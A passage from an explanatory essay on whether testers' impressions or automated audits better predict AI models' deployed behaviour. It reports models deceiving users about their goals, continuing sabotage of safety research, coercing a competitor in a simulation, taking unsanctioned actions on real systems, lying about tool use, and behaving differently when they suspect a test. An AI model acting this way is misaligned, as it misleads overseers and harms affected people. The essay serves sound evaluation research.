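Some critics doubt that either testers or metrics can reveal what a capable model is really like. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, compared Mythos Preview to the cleverest candidate in imperial China's civil service exams, who would write excellent essays on Confucian ethics. A candidate who is able to predict what the examiner wants can score well without having good character. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, objected that Anthropic had seen warning signs in early versions and trained the model until the signs disappeared.

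If they are right, agreement between testers and metrics is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that can detect what people want to see could do well on both. Anthropic reported that 43% of its automated audit conversations with Mythos 5.2 showed signs that awareness of being tested had shaped the model's choices, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) considers the meaning of that figure unclear.

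Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who worked on the Mythos Preview card, only partly accepted this criticism. He agreed that people often talk about alignment in slippery ways, but disagreed with those who consider the good behavior of current models meaningless. Mowshowitz agrees with Soares more than Thomas does, but considers Soares too demanding. He thinks a model would have to be much smarter than Mythos Preview to hide a severe problem from so many different tests and so many people. But he thinks fairly simple strategies could get a dangerous model through all of the tests and past all of those people, if it happened to learn them in training before anyone noticed.

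## How accurate are people's impressions of AI models?

Nobody knows how well testers can predict a model's behavior after release, because no published study seems to have scored their predictions against what the model later did. Evidence on related questions shows that testers' preferences between models can depend on who is testing and how they phrase their requests, that experts can disagree sharply about the same answers, and that people rate flattering chatbots higher. Testers are probably good at noticing a model's tone and how the model differs from the previous version, and much worse at detecting hidden aims or rare behavior.

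### Personal tasks and personal standards

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about "vibe-testing", or judging a model by trying it on one's own prompts. They recruited the volunteers on social media, and nearly all had technical backgrounds. Of the volunteers, 82% had tested models this way, usually by trying tasks from their own work or comparing two models' answers side by side. When asked how they judged answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the answer fit the way they worked.

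Most respondents (86%) had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. A single such experience was enough to answer yes. The result doesn't show that their impressions were right, because nobody checked whether the impression or the benchmark was the better guide to the model's usefulness.

Itzhak and colleagues then ran a separate experiment in which AI models stood in for users. They described four imaginary programmers, had an AI model rewrite coding problems the way each programmer might ask them, and had other AI models judge which of two answers that programmer would prefer. If only one answer worked, it won automatically. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a weaker model from the same company.

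| Imaginary user | Original problems | Neutral rewording | Rewritten for that user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

On the original problems, GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its answer like a tutor, which the judges thought a beginner would like. GPT-5.1 did much better with beginners when the request was written as a beginner might write it. So someone who tries a model on bare problems may be judging its default style rather than how helpful it would be to a person who says what they need.

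The effect was much weaker between two similar Qwen models, where the beginner's preference didn't change. Six graduate students also judged a small sample of the answers. They agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on the original problems, but the results for the rewritten ones were inconclusive, so the reversals may partly reflect the AI judges' own preferences.

If real users behave similarly, two testers can prefer different models and both be right about which is better for their own work. A developer who wants to know how a model will respond to beginners needs testers who write like beginners, which experienced staff may find hard.

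### Disagreement about the same answers

Testers can also disagree about the same output. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four AI models to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute training session, each psychiatrist rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, using written descriptions of each score. They did not know which model wrote each answer.

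The researchers measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or from chance. Researchers commonly call values below .40 poor and values of .60 or more good.

| Quality | One psychiatrist's rating | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Active listening | .295 | .556 |
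| Practical next steps and encouragement | .274 | .532 |
| Relevance | .256 | .507 |
| Correctness | .204 | .434 |
| Empathy | .204 | .435 |
| Severity of possible harm | .186 | .406 |
| Likelihood of harm | .161 | .366 |
| Clarity about the AI's limits | .087 | .223 |
| All ratings together | .269 | .525 |

Averaging scores from more raters gives a steadier result. If one rater has a reliability of r, the average of k similar raters has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). If one psychiatrist's reliability is .269, it would take five to reach .60. Ratings of clarity about the AI's limits would need 16 psychiatrists to reach the same level.

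In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities, which may explain why they disagreed. One first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and usually passed it if it couldn't. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat. The third stressed that an answer could suit one culture and be wrong for another.

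The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether the model was clear enough about its limits. The third psychiatrist gave high scores only to answers that included an explicit reminder that they came from an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. The first was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The first psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4, and the third gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging the two scores would give those 163 answers a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right.

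Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. This is convincing for the ratings of the AI's limits but less certain for the ratings of other qualities. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the study can't show how often they would have rated the same answer differently a second time. People may also describe their ratings in an interview as more principled than they were.

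The statistic also treats a strict rater and a lenient one as disagreeing even if they rank the answers in the same order. The most lenient psychiatrist's average score was 4.19 and the strictest one's was 3.64. A developer could correct for a consistent difference like this, but couldn't recover a ranking from a rater who gives nearly everything a 2.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers involving hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, with an average deviation of about 0.60 points, and least about ADHD, at 0.46. The difference is modest, but their ratings were least consistent where a bad answer could do the most damage.

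Experts don't always disagree this much. Forum AI's experts agreed fairly well on whether news answers were neutral, which is a narrower question than whether an answer would help a distressed person. OpenAI's testers share the Model Spec as a standard, which may make their judgments more similar, but OpenAI's account of its testing doesn't include how often they agree. When a single tester objects to a model, it therefore helps to find out what standard the tester is using before treating the objection as evidence about the model.

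### How flattery affects ratings

Raters who agree can all be wrong in the same direction. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how people rate flattering AI.

In the first experiment, 804 people read about a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They imagined being the writer and read an AI answer that sided with either the writer or the Reddit users. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

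| Effect of the flattering AI, compared with the critical one | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

People called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one, so they apparently didn't recognize that the AI they preferred was flattering them.

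In the second experiment, some people may have marked the critical chatbot down because it was unfair rather than because they preferred flattery. The researchers chose ambiguous conflicts but told this chatbot to treat the user's behavior as "morally unacceptable". In the first experiment, however, the critical answer matched the Reddit users' verdict, and the difference in rated quality was just as large.

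The participants were ordinary users. Professional testers who are looking for flattery may resist it better, though Cheng and colleagues did not test this. People in the first experiment had no personal stake in the dispute, yet just imagining themselves in it made them prefer the flattering answer. A tester who plays the part of a user may have the same bias.

The difference in quality ratings was only about half a point on a seven-point scale, so it matters most when two models are otherwise close. Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove it, because averaging cancels random errors but not a preference that most raters share. OpenAI had this problem when it relied on users' thumbs-up clicks for its GPT-4o update.

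### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Long hands-on experience can also leave people with a mistaken impression of what AI does for them. Researchers at METR, an organization that independently evaluates AI models, studied 16 programmers working on 246 real tasks (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers had contributed to their software projects for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI.

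The programmers forecast that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they believed it had saved them 20%. AI actually increased the time they needed by 19%, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

The measured times came mostly from the programmers' own records of how long each task took, and those records contradicted their overall impression. The programmers were also fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated about .6 with the actual times.

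This is an example of what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. A programmer who finishes a task with AI learns how long it took, but not how long it would have taken without AI. After years of practice, programmers can therefore be good at estimating how long a task will take without knowing how much a tool speeds it up. When they could use AI, the programmers also spent a smaller share of their time writing code and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. Some said this took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster.

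The slowdown applied to early 2025 tools and to projects the programmers knew well. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the first study now needed 18% less time with AI, and new recruits needed 4% less, though both differences are within the margin of error.

In February 2026, METR (2026) called this evidence unreliable and said it probably understated the benefit. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks for the same reason. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. If so, a belief that was wrong in early 2025 may have become true without the programmers getting any better at judging how AI affects their speed.

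METR later surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When asked about the value of their work, they gave lower estimates, between 1.4 and 2 times (METR, 2026). The estimates may differ because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects this is because they knew about the earlier gap between people's beliefs and their measured speed, though they may have overcorrected or may do different work.

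METR also examined the seven respondents who reported the largest gains in value. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Anthropic relied on a similar staff estimate when it assessed how much Mythos Preview sped up AI research. For such surveys, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the workers.

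These studies measured usefulness, not character, but testers can make the same kind of mistake when they judge character. A tester who says that a new model is more honest than the last one is relying on their memory of the last one, unless they try both on the same prompts.

### Surprise at emergent misalignment

Testers also have to know what to look for, which is hard when training can change a model in ways that researchers don't expect. In 2025 Owain Evans and his colleagues reported *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. After they trained a model to write code with security flaws, it also began to give malicious advice and sometimes praised the Nazis.

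Evans said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that his team had run "a little survey" asking people who didn't know the result to predict it. The respondents did not expect it. Evans did not give the number of participants or their scores, so the survey shows that informed people can miss such an effect, but not how often they do. The surprising result also gave the team a reason to run the survey. Researchers seldom ask people to predict a result that everyone would have expected, so surveys like this one will tend to make experts look worse than they are.

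Yet the discovery began with informal testing. One of the researchers, trying out the trained model by hand, happened to ask it how well its values matched those of humans. The model gave itself a surprisingly low score, so the researcher and a colleague tried other questions until one produced a clearly hostile answer. The model gave a bad answer to the published version of that question only about 5% of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have had about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Testing by hand found a problem that people had not predicted, but could easily have missed it.

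### What testers can learn from experience

The table applies Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition to five of a tester's tasks. The entries are inferences from those conditions and the evidence above, since nobody has measured testers' skill directly.

| What the tester judges | Number of cases | Feedback | Clarity of the outcome | Stability of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Thousands of conversations | Immediate | Fairly clear, though tastes differ | High |
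| Flattery | Many | Immediate, if the tester knows what an honest answer would be | Fairly clear | Moderate |
| Change from the previous model | Many | Immediate, with both models at hand | Clear that something changed, less clear whether it matters | Moderate |
| Hidden aims | Few or none confirmed | Rare, and possibly false | Poor | Low |
| Rare acts | Very few | Often only after wide use | Clear once someone finds one | Low |

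Tone is the easiest of these to learn, because every conversation shows it and colleagues can read the same text. Flattery is harder, because it is pleasant and may be mistaken for good judgment. A tester can get clear feedback by describing a plan known to be bad, or by describing a dispute from each side to see whether the model agrees with both.

People who use a model every day may also quickly notice when a new version behaves differently, as Klein's fire lieutenant noticed that a fire was unusual. A developer could easily check this by showing testers a few dozen unlabeled conversations and asking whether each came from the old or the new model.

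However, a tester who compares a new model with the previous one may not notice a fault that both share. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 leading models disputes in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. A tester who is used to that much agreement may think it is normal in a new model.

Hidden aims are the hardest to learn about because the model may give false feedback. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Evans described an Anthropic experiment with a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When a user asked about its goals, the model wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, but that people wouldn't like this. It then told the user that its goal was to be a helpful, harmless assistant. A tester who saw only the answer would have wrongly become more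 confident in the model. Careful review may not be enough either. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors did only modestly better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest research, and the difference could be luck.

Some biases are visible only when someone compares many answers. Evans found that when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst, but it didn't do so when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. A tester who saw only one of these answers could find it reasonable.

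People miss a model's rare acts mainly because they have too few conversations with it. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one conversation out of 1,000. A tester who has 200 conversations with it has only an 18% chance of seeing this, and would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance. If a billion people each had one conversation with the model, it would happen about a million times.

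Those figures hold only if the behavior is equally likely in every conversation, but it may depend on the topic. Evans's team trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with seafood recipes that contained harmful ingredients. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question was about the maritime industry, it gave answers such as stealing cargo from ships. A tester who never mentioned the sea could have talked with it for months without noticing anything wrong.

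A tester's skill may also become outdated as models change. The psychiatrists disagreed much more about whether GPT-5 was clear about its limits than about whether Llama 3.2 was, so a developer can't assume that testers who judged the last model consistently will do the same with the next one.

### Forecasts that nobody has scored

Judging a model's answers is different from predicting how it will behave once millions of people use it, and testers have seen too few releases to learn much about predicting that behavior.

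In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) show a way to score such forecasts, although they tested AI forecasters, not people. They wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether training a particular model on particular examples would make it noticeably more prone to a fault such as deception or flattery. They then trained the models and measured each fault with multiple-choice questions.

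They scored accuracy the same way as the study of nurses' worry, so guessing would get 50%. Leading AI models that read some of the training examples and gave a direct forecast scored between 48% and 65%. A simple formula reached 80%. It combined an AI model's ratings of how strongly and how broadly the examples encouraged bad behavior with how often the fault had appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model being trained already showed it.

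This resembles the result for the pathologists' slide ratings, but the comparison wasn't entirely equal. The AI model that supplied the ratings could search the whole dataset, while the direct forecasters usually saw 100 examples. The formula had also learned its weights from the outcomes of earlier training runs. The multiple-choice tests only approximate how a model behaves in real conversations.

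Human testers could answer similar questions before a release. Each tester would privately write down the probability of a specific outcome rather than report that a model feels slightly off. For example, a tester could estimate the probability that the new model will praise bad plans more often than the old one in its first month of public use. The developer could then score the forecasts against samples of real conversations. A single release could supply dozens of these questions, so testers would get feedback much faster than if they learned only whether the launch went well. But the answers for one release would tend to be right or wrong together, so it would still take several releases to show whether a tester's skill carries over to a new model.

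## Do formal metrics of a model's character deserve the trust given to actuarial rules?

Formal metrics have some of the strengths of an actuarial rule. They apply the same test to every model and cover far more conversations than a tester can. But an actuarial rule is also based on recorded outcomes, and developers have published little about how well test scores predict a model's behavior after release. OpenAI published one such check in June 2026. Its tests predicted many common faults fairly well, but overall they were no more accurate than assuming the new model would behave like the previous one.

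### How an automated audit produces a score

Anthropic measures character partly with an *automated behavioral audit*, in which AI models test another model and grade its behavior. The audit of Claude Mythos Preview worked as follows:

1. Anthropic drew up about 1,150 scenarios, most of them written by hand. In some, a user wants help with something harmful. Others give the model a chance to misbehave on its own initiative, or involve routine requests.
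2. An investigator model acted out each scenario with the model under test. It wrote the user's messages, made up the results of any tools, and could go back to an earlier point and try something else. In some sessions, the tested model worked on a real but isolated computer.
3. A judge model read each session and scored it on several dozen qualities, on a scale that goes up to 10. The qualities included warmth, deception and sycophancy, which Anthropic defines as "unprompted excessive praise or validation of bad ideas".
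4. Anthropic averaged the scores over about 2,300 sessions and compared them with those of earlier models.

Anthropic ran twice as many sessions as there were scenarios because it used both Mythos Preview itself and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with fewer safeguards as investigators. Each model also judged the sessions it had run. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos Preview graded itself generously. There was no quality on which one judge rated Mythos Preview significantly better than an earlier model while the other rated it significantly worse.

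The audit is close to a mechanical rule. It uses the same scenarios and arithmetic for every model in the comparison, but the investigator improvises, so repeating the audit would give slightly different scores. The judge model's score for a single session is more like a tester's impression, because the judge sums up a whole conversation without a formula. The audit then averages thousands of these scores by a fixed procedure.

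A metric of a model's character, such as a sycophancy score, would become an actuarial rule only with a record of how often earlier models with similar scores had flattered real users. Without that record, comparing scores shows only whether the new model did better or worse on the test than earlier ones.

### What thousands of sessions can detect

The audit's clearest advantage over testers is that it covers more conversations. If a behavior occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

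| How often the behavior occurs | 50 conversations | 300 conversations | 2,300 conversations | 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 20 | 92% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Once in 1,000 | 5% | 26% | 90% | almost 100% |
| Once in 10,000 | 0.5% | 3% | 21% | almost 100% |
| Once in 1 million | 0.005% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 10% |

A tester who has 300 conversations with a model will probably meet any fault that occurs once in 20 conversations, so an audit of 2,300 sessions adds little for faults that common. The audit adds most for faults that occur about once in 1,000 conversations. If a fault occurs once in 10,000, the tester has a 3% chance of seeing it, and the audit would probably not include an example either.

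A large sample also makes comparisons between models more reliable. Suppose one model flatters users in 2% of conversations and its successor in 1%. In 2,300 conversations with each, the expected counts are 46 and 23, a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. In 300 conversations with each, the expected counts are 6 and 3, which differ by only about one standard error.

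These calculations treat conversations as random draws, but audit sessions aren't random because the investigator looks for faults. A fault that is rare in ordinary use may therefore be common in the audit. But each scenario gets only two sessions. If a fault appears in only one scenario, and in one of every 20 sessions there, the audit has about a 10% chance of finding it. The real chance may be higher because the investigator can restart a conversation many times within a session.

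### Does the score measure the trait?

A score can be precise without measuring what its name suggests. Sheahan and Carroll, two OpenAI researchers, raise this doubt about Petri in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). Petri is Anthropic's public testing tool and has the same basic design as the company's internal audit. The researchers took 10,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and had 15 models from four developers write new final answers. They then used GPT-5.4 to classify each answer as misaligned or not.

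Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and the two tests ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This is surprising because Petri uses elaborate scenarios about deception and escaping human oversight, while most of the WildChat conversations were short and ordinary, and about 3% were a single greeting.

Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll suggest another explanation, that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults such as hallucination and failure to follow instructions. If so, a good score is evidence that a model is generally well made, but much weaker evidence about whether it would deceive someone in a crisis. They don't know which explanation is right. Rankings can't settle the question if newer models tend to do better on every test. It would be more useful to check whether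 a model's deception score predicts its later deception better than its score for following instructions does.

Even a valid average can hide a weakness in a particular situation. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far on essentially every dimension it could measure, and outside testers found that early versions never sabotaged safety research unprompted. But when the testers gave these versions records in which the model seemed to have already begun a small act of sabotage, one version continued it in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. The testers noted that a model might never meet such a situation in real use, since it would first have to begin the sabotage itself.

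### Situations the audit leaves out

An automated audit can't expose a fault that none of its scenarios brings out, however many sessions it runs. Anthropic's first 24-hour check of Mythos Preview included a large automated audit, but the worst incidents came to light only later, in monitored internal use. The monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses, and clear dishonesty in fewer than one in 500,000. A random sample of 2,300 responses would have had less than a 0.5% chance of including a clearly dishonest one.

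Anthropic has since added scenarios that continue real sessions in which a model behaved badly. This makes the audit more realistic, but Anthropic acknowledges that it can favor a new model. If the new model has equally serious faults in different situations, it will look safer than it is.

Andon Labs, an outside testing company, had an early version of Mythos Preview compete with older Claude models at running simulated vending machines. Mythos Preview made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut them off in order to dictate the competitor's prices. Neither of the older models did anything comparable. Anthropic's tests had found the final version more considerate than earlier models, but few of those tests combined long tasks with competition, as this one did. Andon Labs never tested the final version.

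A model that misbehaves less often can also do more harm, because people give capable models harder work and supervise them less. If a new model makes half as many reckless mistakes per task but does five times as many tasks, it makes two and a half times as many mistakes in total. Anthropic therefore believed that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model and probably also posed the greatest alignment risk of any of its models.

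A later model's audit scores gave little warning of how it would act in an unfamiliar setting. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had behaved slightly worse in tests than Mythos Preview, about as well as Opus 4.8, and better than all other earlier Claude models. Then, in 9 of 43 runs of an outside cybersecurity test, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had given it internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would misbehave in ordinary use.

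### Models that recognize the test

Anthropic researchers looked for signs that Mythos Preview suspected a test, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. Excluding scenarios that openly mentioned testing, the model appeared to privately consider that it was being tested in about 29% of the audit transcripts. The share of individual responses was 7.6%, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary coding sessions inside the company. The audit's dramatic scenarios may explain part of the difference, since a model might also suspect a test in an equally dramatic real situation.

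To estimate how much this affected the scores, the researchers weakened the internal signals associated with recognizing a test and reran the audit on an early version of the model. Misaligned behavior increased moderately, mostly because the model became more willing to help users with harmful requests. Deception increased only slightly, with no session scoring above 4 out of 10. Even then, the model behaved better than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had with their signals intact. The audit therefore probably made Mythos Preview look somewhat better than it was, without changing its rank. This assumes that weakening the signals removed most of the model's suspicion that it was being tested, which is hard to verify.

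Anthropic reported 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. These figures can't be compared with the 29% for Mythos Preview, because they count only transcripts in which evaluation awareness seems to have shaped something the model did. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how, or how much, the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behavior. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell whether to trust its scores less than those of earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

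### Training toward the test

A metric becomes less informative if developers train the model to do well on it. Anthropic says its assessments, apart from a review of the model's behavior during training, don't reuse prompts or detailed scenarios from training. It also keeps the audit's scenarios private so that future models won't learn them from public data.

These precautions make memorization less likely, but Anthropic also runs the audit regularly during training, and it changed Mythos Preview's training several times to address reckless behavior. If a developer uses a test to decide what to fix, the model may improve mainly in the kinds of situations the test covers.

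Choosing the version with the best score can mislead even without such training. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, and chance errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the top scorer will look about 0.15 points better than it is, on average. Testing the chosen version on new scenarios corrects this, for the same reason that Meehl wanted researchers to test formulas on new cases.

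New models don't always score better, however. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had done slightly worse than an Opus model on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behavior.

### Too few models to check the scores

To turn an audit into an actuarial rule, a developer would have to compare the scores of many models with their later behavior. With five models, the correlation between a score and later behavior would have to exceed about .88 to be statistically significant, and with ten, about .63. By Dawes's estimate of 15 to 20 cases per cue, finding the best weights for an audit with 30 scores would take at least 450 models. Developers also revise their audits, so they would have to retest old models to get comparable scores.

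Weighting the qualities equally would avoid the need for so many models. Anthropic marks the qualities for which a higher or lower score is clearly better, and adding up those scores would be a sensible rule by Dawes's standards. But without outcomes to check it against, nobody could say how accurate the rule was, and it would count a lack of humor as heavily as deception.

### Tests built from real conversations

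In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI partly avoid the shortage of models by forecasting how often each kind of fault will occur in a new model. They take a large random sample of ChatGPT conversations with the current model and cut each off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next answer, and AI graders count the faults. After release, the same graders count faults in real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

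They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models and tracked 20 kinds of fault. They fixed their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes but after the model's release, because they had improved the method in the meantime. The table shows five of the results in faults per 100,000 answers.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
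| Lying about its use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers' forecast for this fault was too low by a factor of 21. They also expected emotional reliance to drop slightly, but it more than doubled.

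Across all 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates correlated .91 on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence of forecasting skill because some faults are always common and others always rare, so a forecaster who copied the previous model's rates could also get a high correlation.

The researchers made that comparison for GPT-5.4. Their forecasts were more accurate than the previous model's rates for 11 of the 20 faults, but no more accurate on average. Among the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were more accurate for 8. A developer wouldn't know in advance which faults would change that much, but a warning matters most for those.

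The method outperformed one of OpenAI's existing tests, which consists of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Among faults that both methods covered and whose rates changed by at least that much, the simulated conversations predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. For example, extremist content in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 answers between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but the difficult prompts didn't detect the rise because both models failed 0.0% of those about extremism.

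Williams and colleagues also made the older test actuarial by relating its scores to the actual fault rates of three earlier models. For help with nonviolent wrongdoing, this rule predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, while the simulation predicted 12.0. The actual rate was 11.4. A rule based on the real outcomes of only three models can therefore predict worse than a method that isn't based on real outcomes.

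Tests built from real conversations are also harder to recognize as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled 99–100% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of both real and simulated conversations.

The largest forecasting errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real settings. The researchers estimate that if the simulation had imitated ChatGPT perfectly, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. If so, better engineering could remove much of the error.

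Other limits are more fundamental. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The sample also left out business customers and conversations with attached files. None of the 20 faults was flattery or coldness, so the results don't show whether the method would have detected the problem with the GPT-4o update.

Long tasks with tools, where Mythos Preview's worst incidents occurred, are especially hard to simulate because an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. For coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, the researchers had another AI model imitate the tools. This model had access to the original session, the code and examples of past results, and its imitations were so realistic that a third model could not tell simulated sessions from real ones. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the simulations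 can forecast a new model's behavior.

Researchers outside the company could use the public WildChat dataset instead of private conversations, an approach Sheahan and Carroll tested. Forecasts of ChatGPT's fault rates based on WildChat were typically within a factor of about three, but the errors were about 37 times larger for faults related to tools and longer tasks. Even the best sample of past conversations can miss new uses. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) argues that some failures appear only once a model is exposed to the full variety of real use, and proposes finding them from how users respond.

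### Judges calibrated to experts

If an AI grader misses a fault both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though it is wrong. Someone therefore has to check whether the grader notices what a knowledgeable person would. Goldfarb and colleagues did this for AI answers about the news, but they have an interest in the result because they work for Forum AI, a company whose business is based on this kind of evaluation.

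The company interviewed senior experts and turned their reasoning into written standards. Two other experts applied the standards independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The researchers adjusted an AI judge to reproduce these decisions, then tested it on new items, usually about 150.

| What they judged | Agreement between the two experts | AI judge's match with the final labels |
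|---|---|---|
| Type of source | .83 | .81 |
| Whether a government controls the source | .69 | .97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | .72 | .86 |
| Direction of any political lean | .65 | .79 |

The columns use different scales, so the AI judge did not necessarily match the experts better than the experts matched each other. In the first column, 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The second column is an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and is not corrected for chance. If 80% of answers were neutral, a judge that called every answer neutral would score .71.

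The researchers also asked two AI coding agents to create their own standards from a brief description of the task. In identifying bad sources, the calibrated judge had an agreement of .79 with the experts (where 0 is again chance), compared with .03 and .30 for the agents' systems. But the agents' scores were lower partly because they had never seen the experts' definition of a bad source. Giving an ordinary model the written standards would show whether calibration adds anything beyond them.

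Agreement was much weaker for whole answers. The calibrated judge's ranking of answers by the quality of their sources correlated only .37 with the experts' ranking, though the agents' systems did worse, at .14 and .16. Metrics of character may have the same weakness, because they usually require a judgment about a whole conversation.

Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth, and that a different panel might have set different standards. A calibrated judge resembles the formulas Goldberg derived from psychologists' judgments. It can apply the experts' standards more consistently and to far more cases, but it will also repeat their mistakes.

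### How far Meehl's result transfers

Meehl's result is about how to combine information, whereas audits and testers differ mainly in how they collect it. The result therefore supports using a fixed procedure to combine the evidence about a model, including testers' recorded impressions, but it does not show that an audit score is better evidence than an impression.

The best argument for trusting the metrics is that even a poor rule can predict better than experts, as Pennsylvania's parole formula did. A seriously flawed audit might also predict a model's behavior better than testers do, especially since it applies the same standards to every model and covers more conversations. OpenAI's study gives some direct support, because its simulated conversations usually predicted the direction of large changes in a fault. However, the study compared only mechanical forecasts, so it doesn't show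 how well testers would have done.

The best argument against trusting these metrics as much is that Meehl's rules had advantages that audits lack. Researchers knew which outcome they wanted to predict and had relevant cues, while a developer has to guess which faults a new model might have. No way of weighting OpenAI's metrics could have revealed GPT-4o's flattery, for example, because none of them measured it. Models also change with every release, and developers can train them to do well on the metrics, whereas nobody had trained parolees to do well on Burgess's 21 factors.

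Meehl's result therefore applies best to common faults in ordinary conversations, where a developer can test a model on a sample of real use and check the forecasts within weeks. It applies poorly to rare acts during long tasks, which no metric has a good record of predicting. Testers are unlikely to do better at finding these acts by chance, because they see far fewer conversations, but one of them may think of a situation the audit left out.

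## What would each way of weighing impressions do in a release decision?

In the example below, delaying a release whenever testers object is better than ignoring them, but only because releasing a faulty model is much worse than a delay and the testers don't raise too many false alarms. All the numbers are invented, since no developer seems to have published real ones.

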